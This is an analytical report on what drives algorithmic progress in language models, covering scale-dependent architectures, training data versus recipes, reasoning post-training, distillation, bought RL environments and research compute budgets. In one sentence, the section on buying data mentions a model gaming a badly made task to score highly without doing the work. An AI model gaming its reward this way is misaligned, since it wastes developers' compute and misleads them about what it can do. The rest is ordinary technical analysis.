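The Transformer's advantage of about 1,300x includes the benefit of dividing compute correctly between model size and training data, so Gundlach and colleagues split it into two factors. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers that follow the Kaplan rule contributes 352x, and the Chinchilla correction contributes 3.7x. Everything else contributes 2.6x, a figure that depends heavily on the 2x they took from the literature for mixture-of-experts designs. The three factors multiply to about 3,360x.

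| Innovation | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Base-10 logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All others | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. Logarithmic shares add up to 100% and don't depend on the order in which we count the innovations. If we instead measured how much of the total gain would disappear without each innovation, we would get 99.7% for the Transformer, 73% for the Chinchilla correction and 62% for the others, which add up to well over 200%. The drawback of logarithmic shares is that they can make a large effect look modest. The Chinchilla correction has only 16% of the total, but a developer who ignored it would need nearly four times the compute.

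Gundlach and colleagues have revised the total gain to 3,360x and the share from the two scale-dependent innovations to 88%, but older figures from this project still circulate. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the first version, attributes 91% of the gains to these innovations, and other articles quote a total of over 20,000x.

A gain of 3,360x over 11 years is about 2.1x per year. Ho and colleagues estimated a total gain 6.5 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues think the gap could come from better data, many small untested innovations or an error in their slopes.

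Measured algorithmic progress therefore partly reflects the growth of training runs. If developers had discovered the same algorithms but kept their training runs small, the gains would have been far smaller. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in its August 2026 article *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that the total gain would have been about 155x if training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. That estimate used the paper's earlier fits, but the current fits give a similar result. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would have delivered in ten years.

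Much of the progress that analysts have credited to research therefore also depended on spending on larger training runs. A laboratory that cannot afford large runs gets less from the same published algorithm. It may also overlook the algorithm's value, because small tests show only a small gain.

### Progress relative to what?

Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on the reference method. A developer might train a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same recipe but 3.5 times as much compute as the year before. The reference could be a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters on every token. If mixture-of-experts designs always need half as much compute as the reference for the same performance, each year's model has the same compute-equivalent gain of 2, so algorithmic progress is 0% per year.

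If the reference is an LSTM, the fitted slopes imply that the modern Transformer's advantage grows with compute as C^0.39. When compute grows 3.5-fold a year, the measured gain therefore grows by a factor of 3.5^0.39, or about 63% per year. After five years, the developer could report more than 11-fold algorithmic progress without having changed its algorithms.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% is how much faster the compute needed to match these models with LSTMs is growing than the developer's own training compute. Nobody plans to match them with LSTMs, so the figure is of little use for predicting next year's model. A forecaster who wants to know what research will add at a fixed budget should compare new methods with current ones, and a fast historical rate does not guarantee any progress on that comparison.

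It is less clear how far this problem affects the regression by Ho and colleagues. Their data include many Transformers of different sizes and dates. If later Transformers were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, a regression on those models alone should find no progress. But their data go back to 2012, and their main equation uses the same scaling exponents for LSTMs and Transformers, so it cannot represent a Transformer advantage that grows with compute. The time terms may absorb some of that advantage. Because compute and publication date rise together, the data offer little help in separating it from progress over time.

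### How far to trust the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments on eight chips over three days, and every run used less than about 10^18 FLOP. Their result for 2023 therefore depends on extrapolating the fitted curves by at least four orders of magnitude. The LSTM comparison requires extrapolating further, to the compute at which an LSTM would match a 2023 Transformer, which is roughly 10^25 FLOP on the fitted curves. That is more than seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM they trained. Anson Ho, whose estimate they were trying to explain, accepts that scale-dependent innovations matter a great deal, but he calls the extrapolation heroic in his review for Epoch AI. The degree of scale dependence could itself change with scale.

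Small errors in slope produce very large errors over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents 25% smaller or larger. When they tilted the line around the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they changed the exponent without adjusting the coefficient A, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million. The first method is the fairer test, because the second also moves the curve away from the measured losses. Even so, the narrower range includes both the 22,000x of Ho and colleagues and values less than a fortieth as large, so the rough agreement between 3,360x and 22,000x is weak support for either estimate.

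In all of these cases, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together still account for most of the log gains, and the ranking of the algorithms is much more reliable than the estimate of the total gain.

The statistical error of each exponent is only about 0.001, but that assumes Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs equally well. For each design, they tested eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, but they did not search most other settings at every size. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so better settings might give LSTMs a steeper line. Some checks are reassuring. Adding a second layer made the LSTM worse at every size, and so did dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, at the one size where they compared results with and without it.

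The experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens, whereas current models handle hundreds of thousands. If the Transformer's main strength is its use of distant tokens, such short passages understate its advantage. On the other hand, the LSTM's training followed an established recipe that adjusted it only for dependencies within 32 tokens, which may have worsened its results.

The 352-fold gap is also between the Transformer and a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012. According to *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, reaches a lower training loss than Transformers with the same compute. Its designers had years of Transformer research to learn from, but their result suggests that recurrent networks had a lot of room for improvement. Without the Transformer, researchers would probably have closed some of the gap by other means, so the 352-fold figure overstates how much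 the field would have lost.

Gundlach and colleagues probably erred in the other direction by assuming that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant 2x gain. Forethought points to two scaling studies in which the gain grows with compute, one giving 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at only 10^20. Using 7x instead of 2x raises the total to about 12,000x and lowers the Transformer's share from 72% to 63%. Nearly all of the log gains then come from scale-dependent innovations.

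Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data and studied no innovations from after 2023, so we cannot use their results to determine how much of today's progress comes from new algorithms.

### An earlier attempt in Chicago

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already asked which innovations depend on scale, because they wanted to know whether restrictions on chips could stop progress in language models. They called the innovations that depend on scale "compute-dependent" and the rest "compute-independent".

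For most innovations, the estimated gain comes from the paper that introduced them. The original Transformer matched or beat the best earlier English-French translation model with about 23 times less compute, and a larger version performed about as well as a competing system that had used 52 times as much compute. The Transformer's estimated gain is therefore 20–50x. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply a gain of about 90x at the smaller Transformer's level of compute. The estimate from the translation tests may be lower because the competitors were stronger than a plain LSTM. The 52x figure also slightly overstates the gain, since that competitor was an ensemble, a group of models that together use several times the compute of one.

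The estimated 7–11x gain from mixture-of-experts designs is less reliable at the upper end. The 11x figure comes from comparing the chip-hours needed to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which differ in much more than their use of mixture-of-experts. Many people also think that Llama model was trained wastefully.

Sanderson and colleagues also trained small models of two sizes. Some used sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, or multi-query attention, which shares part of the attention calculation to save memory.

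| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three of the above | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |

They interpret this as support for their classification, since layer normalization and rotary encoding show gains at both sizes, while sparse attention and multi-query attention do better at the larger size. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that continued, little of the gain would remain at the scale of a leading model, but two sizes are too few to tell whether it would. Each run also lasted 50,000 steps, compared with about 600,000 for full training, so the results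 may reflect how quickly the models improve early on.

The figure for sparse attention at the larger size also looks like a mistake. That model finished with a lower loss than the unmodified one (3.42 against 3.54), which should give a gain above 1 under Sanderson and colleagues' definition. The experiments are stronger evidence that small-scale results change with size than that any particular innovation is an exception.

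### What the experiments leave out

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers a broader range of innovations in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The February 2026 essay is based partly on the first version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues. Byrnes says he wrote it quickly and has no experience training language models. Its value is mostly in its five-category classification.

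Improvements to the core learning algorithm include everything in the ablations above. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, these have added up to no more than about 10x since 2018, or 30% a year. He allows up to 3x for mixture-of-experts designs, 1.5x for the other components that Gundlach and colleagues tested and 2x for those they did not. He also suggests that the Kaplan rule survived until 2022 because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding the error took a series of expensive runs.

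His next category is innovations that let models handle long passages, which he considers important but cannot quantify. Another is optimizations for particular hardware. These can save a lot of money, but the gains are limited because no one can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. The remaining categories are better training data and changes that he does not think fit a measure of efficiency, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback or the ability to work with images.

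Byrnes applies his account to nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat costs about $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6x, the core algorithm 5x, optimizations 2.5x and better data 8x. On a logarithmic scale, the core algorithm would account for a quarter of the saving. Because he chose these factors to multiply to 600, they show only that his account is possible.

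Byrnes is more sceptical of a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithmic progress was about 4x per year, which would be 16,000x over seven years. He suspects that some of it is double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity, then buys more chips, and communication between them lowers this to 40%. If its engineers restore the 60%, the company may record a 1.5x algorithmic gain. An outside analyst who has already counted all the new chips as additional compute would count the same improvement twice. Several readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, which could be much faster than the rate in 2020. Byrnes changed his wording but still found such a large acceleration hard to believe.

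According to one reader's comment, which the reader said Anthropic's Claude had mostly drafted, large training runs used 30% of theoretical capacity in 2019, 46% in 2022 and about 39% in 2025. Engineers have evidently done a lot of work just to keep up with larger clusters and faster chips, and almost none of that work would appear in a year-on-year comparison of compute.

The same reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only half a dozen innovations, while DeepSeek and its competitors use dozens more, and estimated the gain from the Muon optimizer alone at about 2x. A co-author replied that these innovations came after mid-2023, when the periods covered by their study and by Ho and colleagues' both end. That is a fair defence of the decomposition, but it means that 72% is the Transformer's share of progress up to 2023 and may be much too high for the years since.

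The reader also pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two families of open models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, even though it followed the inefficient Kaplan rule. No published algorithm obviously explains this. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books, which might account for the difference, though he could not rule out better tuning or techniques that DeepMind had kept secret.

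Some readers also rejected the boundary between algorithms and other sources of progress. They argued that reinforcement learning has a compute-equivalent gain like any other method, because it lets a small model match a larger one trained without it. And if a better algorithm generates the training data, the resulting gain counts as both algorithmic and data progress. Anson Ho doubts that scale dependence is the whole explanation, because models improved over the year before his review even though training compute grew little. He thinks better data is the more likely cause.

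## Separating better data and post-training from better algorithms

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved 10x per year between them, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, points out that it is hard to believe design changes alone produced such a gain, because the two networks are not very different. Better training data and better post-training could each explain part of it.

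The usual measures cannot separate better data and post-training from better algorithms, because analysts count any improvement that compute does not explain as algorithmic. In the 2024 regression by Ho and colleagues, most of the gain was in the data term rather than the parameter term. Anson Ho considers this weak evidence for better data, since small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. A better network that learned more from each token would also produce a gain in the data term.

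### Why loss cannot compare datasets

Gundlach and colleagues could compare networks by their loss because all the networks learned from the same kind of text. When the training text differs, comparing losses is no longer fair. A model trained on web forums will predict forum posts better than a model trained on textbooks, even if the textbook model answers questions better. Testing each model on unseen text from its own corpus doesn't help, because some text is easier to predict, and a poor model trained on repetitive boilerplate would still have a low loss.

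To compare datasets, researchers have to test what the models trained on them can do, which makes the results noisier and dependent on the choice of tests.

### The case for data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters should split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, and that data accounts for much of what they now call algorithmic progress. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its architecture and training setup are nearly identical to those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet it performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions similar to those in the benchmarks. Llama 2 is probably still better at answering questions about obscure forum posts from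 2008, which benchmarks don't cover.

This comparison doesn't hold compute fixed, because Qwen3's dataset was also bigger. Millidge admits that he offers little detailed evidence and relies on his experience in the field. He accepts that some algorithmic advances were real, above all reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, although he thinks this too depends heavily on data. To separate the effects of data and algorithms, he proposes training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same compute each time.

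Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, made a similar suggestion in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026). He argued that models may need about as many examples to learn a skill as they did a few years ago, while developers have greatly widened and improved the range of examples.

### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

In September 2026, Patel and Han, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, published a larger version of the experiment Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public model recipe and one public corpus. A recipe covers the architecture, optimizer, starting weights, learning-rate schedule and similar choices. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora run from OpenWebText, made up of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which uses trained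 classifiers to select pages from a much larger web crawl.

Patel and Han trained combinations of these from scratch at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. For each combination, they chose the best model size by its loss on unseen text from the same corpus, which is a fair comparison because the corpus doesn't change. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They credited a new recipe or corpus with the reduction in compute needed to match the old one's score.

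| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain at 10^19 FLOP | Gain per year | Interval (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus: OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb | 12.0 | 1.51 | 1.45–1.57 |
| Recipe: GPT-2 to OLMo-2 | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.19–1.29 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

The separate gains multiply to about 44x, about three times the joint gain of about 15x. Patel and Han nonetheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent. Their evidence comes from 49 models, each trained with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, one for each pairing of seven recipes with seven corpora. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and a fixed number for each corpus accounts for 88% of the variance in scores.

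Both results can be true, because the formula adds up test scores while the table multiplies savings in compute. The two would have to agree only if scores rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, which is unlikely for small models that score close to chance. A formula can also fit 49 models well on average and still be wrong about the one that combines the newest recipe with the newest corpus. Each cell in the grid comes from a single training run, so noise may also explain some of the difference.

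The shortfall affects how much credit data should get. If the gains multiplied, data would account for about 66% of the total on a logarithmic scale. With a joint gain of 15x, data's share depends on which improvement is counted first. If both separate figures start from the 2019 combination, improving the data first contributes 12x and the new recipe adds only 1.25x, so data gets 92%. Improving the recipe first contributes 3.7x and data adds about 4x, so data gets 52%. On these tests, better data was responsible for at least half of the gain, but Patel and Han's headline figure, "3.24 times as much as recipes", is more precise than the experiment allows.

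The result is close to Byrnes's guess for nanochat (8x from data and 5x from the core algorithm) and mildly supports it.

### What changes at larger scale

The largest of these runs used about a millionth of the compute behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Patel and Han expect data selection to matter less for big models. A small model wastes some of its limited capacity on bad text, but a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times, which usually works worse than training once on a larger, less filtered collection. This shortage is worse because developers often train on up to 100 times more text than would be optimal for training alone, to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

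On the other hand, the experiment mostly measures the quality of newer corpora and misses the advantage of their size. At a common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, so even the largest runs would probably not have exhausted it. A leading model needs trillions of tokens, so OpenWebText alone would be far too small to train one.

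The experiment probably undervalues recipes more seriously. For example, OLMo-2 adds a normalization step inside the attention calculation that may help only in larger models. Other changes keep training from becoming unstable or running out of memory as models grow. Such a change might have a compute-equivalent gain of about 1 at 10^19 FLOP, yet a run at 10^26 might fail without it. Patel and Han think that making large amounts of compute usable was the main contribution of model research, and their 3.7x estimate doesn't capture it. They also gave every model the same tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens, which excludes any gains from better tokenizers or from handling long documents.

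The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, which draws on 22 sources, including computer code, patents and legal opinions, came out worse than the older OpenWebText. Most of that material helps little with multiple-choice questions in English prose, and a programming test could easily reverse the ranking. UltraFineWeb's classifiers, by contrast, are built to select text that improves model performance. Some of the 12x may therefore reflect a closer match between the corpus and this kind of test, which is the effect Millidge describes.

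Tuning is another source of error. Ai2 had published good learning rates for small versions of OLMo-2, while Patel and Han had to estimate them for the other recipes. They think the uncertainty about recipes is larger than the intervals in the table.

Their joint rate of 1.57x per year is about half the 3x that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. The difference may come from scale-dependent innovations, or from data that the experiment leaves out, such as synthetic text and work by paid experts. Most of the corpora are selections from Common Crawl, a finite archive of web pages, so there is a limit to how much further developers can filter them.

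### How much reasoning training added

The experiment also covers only pretraining, although Patel and Han credit reinforcement learning with many of the gains of the past two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. That acceleration began roughly when reasoning models appeared, which is consistent with Patel and Han's view. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its models through post-training alone. If that is right, better pretraining data cannot explain OpenAI's progress over that period.

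Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025), in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, tried to express this change as a multiple of compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1, then divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. The result on GPQA Diamond was about 9x. They also tried two mathematics benchmarks and other pairs of models, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on.

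This is a single jump, so it doesn't give a yearly rate. Only about half of it (in logarithmic terms) comes from training, and the rest comes from extended thinking. Ho and Berg could separate the two because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking. With it, the model produces 10–20 times as many tokens, so that half of the gain takes extra computation for every answer.

The method has biases in both directions. OpenAI improved its methods from one GPT model to the next, but the curve attributes all of that improvement to compute, which overstates the effect of compute and understates the gain from reasoning. The choice of benchmarks overstates the gain, because it favours tasks whose answers a computer can check, and reasoning training works best on those. In a wider set of benchmarks, about 10% showed essentially no improvement, and gains in creative writing were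 small. Ho and Berg also had to guess which models form a pair, since o3, for instance, may have come from GPT-4.1.

### Better reinforcement learning, or just more of it?

Reasoning models have also improved because developers used more compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that this stage used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Part of the progress between those two models is therefore ordinary scaling, but outsiders don't know enough about the compute budgets to say how much. Apart from gains for single techniques, the only published rate of post-training progress that Epoch AI found is 3x per year, an informal estimate that Anthropic gave without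 explaining its reasoning.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how performance responds to compute in this stage. They fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of unseen mathematics problems that the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve.

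Some changes to the recipe only get a model to the same ceiling sooner, such as one that reduced the time chips spend waiting for each other. Others raise the ceiling, as when more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates a model's answers and the software that updates its weights calculate slightly different probabilities, and the added precision reduces the mismatch.

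Progress is hard to measure in units of compute when a change raises the maximum score a method can reach. On these curves, the version without the fix could never solve 55% of the problems, however long it trained, so the compute-equivalent gain at that score is infinite. A finite compute-equivalent gain for post-training applies only to scores that the old method could also have reached.

The effects of post-training are also hard to separate from those of pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's loss after pretraining predicted its performance after reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and the same pattern appeared in a language model trained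 on mathematical text. If improving the pretraining data has the same effect as adding more of it, some of the progress that seems to come from post-training comes from pretraining data.

The best division of compute shifted as budgets grew, with the best share for reinforcement learning rising from 5% to 32% for the chess model with 20 million parameters. These budgets are tiny, so the percentages are not a guide for leading laboratories. Forecasts are unreliable even for small increases in compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that fitted curves predicted mathematics results well up to twice the compute used for the fit, but did worse on coding and planning.

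### Compute hidden in a teacher

Distillation can make data appear to replace more compute than it does if the teacher's training is left out. DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train its teacher, an apparent gain of 33x. Including the teacher's training brings the total for the first student to 103%, so no compute was saved. If the same teacher trained ten such students, the average would fall to 13% each, a gain of about 8x. The 33x figure is reasonable for a company that already owns the teacher, but not for a newcomer without access to one.

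The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows how easily a reported training total can omit the compute spent on a teacher model. It gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, of which post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours. During post-training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills from its R1 models into V3. According to Ho and Berg, the teacher was a version of R1 built on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5. The total excludes both the training of V2.5 and the reinforcement learning that turned it into a teacher.

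Synthetic data raises the same problem, since a large model often generates the text used to train a smaller one. Developers also save successful attempts from reinforcement learning and use them as examples for later models, so compute used for one model becomes data for the next. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the price of running a model of fixed quality has fallen about threefold per year.

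### Buying data

Developers now buy much of their data for post-training from specialised companies. For *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments*, Barber and Denain (2026) interviewed 18 people at such companies and at AI developers. A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated workplace where a model can practise, such as a copy of the Airbnb website. A task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a program then checks the model's answer.

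The interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare cases near $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

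This is still far less than developers spend on compute, but the gap is smaller for a single task. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers use about $2,400 of compute to train on each task. A badly made task can waste all of that compute, for example if the model finds a way to get a high score without doing the work. Developers also have to keep paying for harder tasks as the model improves, because it learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. One interviewee suggested discarding tasks once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

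We can't tell from the spending how much of the improvement comes from the experts' knowledge. *Rethinking the Data Moat*, a newsletter article from MBI Deep Dives, describes a disagreement about this. Patel considers human expert data critical, whereas the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks environments improved mostly because labs learned what to build. If Greenblatt is right, a competitor could spend the same amount with the same vendors and get worse results.

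Further improvement may also become harder. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought argues that most past gains in data quality came from extracting what people already knew. For example, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Once models match the best experts, developers will have to create better examples than any person could supply. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible. It adds that data in many fields is already close to expert level, so the effect is probably small if progress in those fields has not slowed.

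Spending on environments spreads less knowledge than spending on a published algorithm. Anyone can download UltraFineWeb or copy OLMo-2's recipe, but developers rarely reveal which environments they bought. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive contract costs 4–5 times as much as a non-exclusive one, so some developers evidently pay a large premium to keep data from competitors. Others build environments themselves, partly to hide their training priorities. Knowledge spreads mainly through vendors, which can sell the same non-exclusive environment to several developers and use what they learn from one customer to improve the product for the next.

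## What it takes to produce an innovation: researchers, experiments and AI assistance

Besides data, funding for AI research pays for compute for experiments, researchers and, increasingly, the work of AI systems. Experiments are the easiest of these to study from outside, because research papers usually describe the models the researchers trained.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, started with Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the best open models of 2024. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in these models or their predecessors, and found the paper that introduced each one. For each paper, he added up the training compute of every model, including those in the ablations. Where he could, he also recorded the capacity of the hardware in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). An Nvidia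 H100 chip has a capacity of about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

| Innovation | Year | Compute for the paper's experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory over many chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1,000 |
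| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | Unknown |

These are small amounts by current standards. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at a quarter of its capacity, repeating all the experiments in the Transformer paper would cost about $90. The Chinchilla experiments would cost about $230,000. The figures for all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a sixth of the compute in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training stage and would cost about $3.3 million.

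However, Barnett found that the compute used to develop an innovation rose 2.53-fold per year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold per year, so spending on the experiments for each innovation must have nearly doubled each year.

This trend excludes nine innovations that needed a negligible number of operations. Eight of them do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to show that it still worked, but they needed many chips for a short time. One 2021 method for dividing training among chips required hardware with the capacity of about 480 H100s.

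### What a cap on compute would have blocked

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, examined whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by restricting compute. He calculated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half if they had been limited to eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

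The "about half" figure is an average over a decade in which experiments kept growing. All eight innovations from 2024 took at least 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is more than GPT-2's training compute, so the first cap would have blocked all of them. The result for eight H100s is also weak evidence about recent research, because Barnett has no hardware figure for 13 of the innovations, including all eight from 2024. If the trends continue, he expects the median innovation of 2028 to need about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that need a significant amount of compute to take about 10^24 FLOP. He says caps at those levels might slow progress, even though they would be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

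On the other hand, a limit on hardware mostly delays research, because researchers can run the same chips for longer. At a quarter of their capacity, eight H100s would finish the Transformer paper's experiments in under six hours and the Chinchilla experiments in about 20 months. Researchers short of compute would also stop unpromising runs earlier and might look for ideas that take less compute to test. They might therefore have needed less compute than Barnett's figures, which are a lower bound on what they used.

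### Cheap to invent, expensive to confirm

Barnett's count gives every innovation the same weight, so a tool for splitting text counts as much as the Transformer. His finding that half of the innovations needed little compute is therefore compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most of the gains come from two scale-dependent ones. The 21 innovations that needed the least compute together account for only 0.5% of the catalogue's total.

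Weighting the innovations by their share of the gains up to 2023 changes the result. A cap at GPT-2's compute would have allowed the Transformer, which accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gains, but blocked the Chinchilla correction, which accounts for 16%. The Transformer already beat its competitors in small experiments. The older Kaplan rule, which Chinchilla corrected, did little harm at small scale, so small experiments would hardly have exposed its error.

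Inventing the Transformer took relatively little compute, but its estimated 1,300-fold advantage over an LSTM applies to a training run with hundreds of times more compute than all the experiments in the original paper combined.

Confirming that an idea still works in a bigger model can take as much compute as the original research. One example in Barnett's catalogue is "fill-in-the-middle" training, which teaches a model to supply a missing passage from the text on either side. The original research used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek then used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP to test it again. In most cases the catalogue includes only the first paper, not later tests at larger scale.

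It also omits failed experiments, the earlier research each innovation built on, post-training methods and anything closed laboratories kept secret. We therefore can't determine from published papers how much a leading developer spends on experiments.

### Where a laboratory's compute goes

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on compute in 2024, using press reports of figures that the company had shown to investors.

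| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | About $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research and development | About $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development in 2024 is uncertain. It reportedly spent $3 billion on "training compute" and recorded another $1 billion for "research compute", a cost it spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which means $2 billion of actual research spending in 2024 and $5 billion altogether. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion. The figures come from investor documents dated September 2024, so they also rely on a forecast for the last quarter.

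Outsiders also have to estimate the cost of the final runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values give roughly $400 million, so GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the estimated $0.5 billion for final runs. Even if it cost twice as much, final runs would still be less than a fifth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute.

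A similar pattern holds at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year and Z.ai $216 million.

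Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can learn from published papers, rumours and the outputs of better models. MiniMax fits this idea, and Anthropic says it collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to distil the model. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. Three companies are too few to show how much less experimentation companies behind the frontier need.

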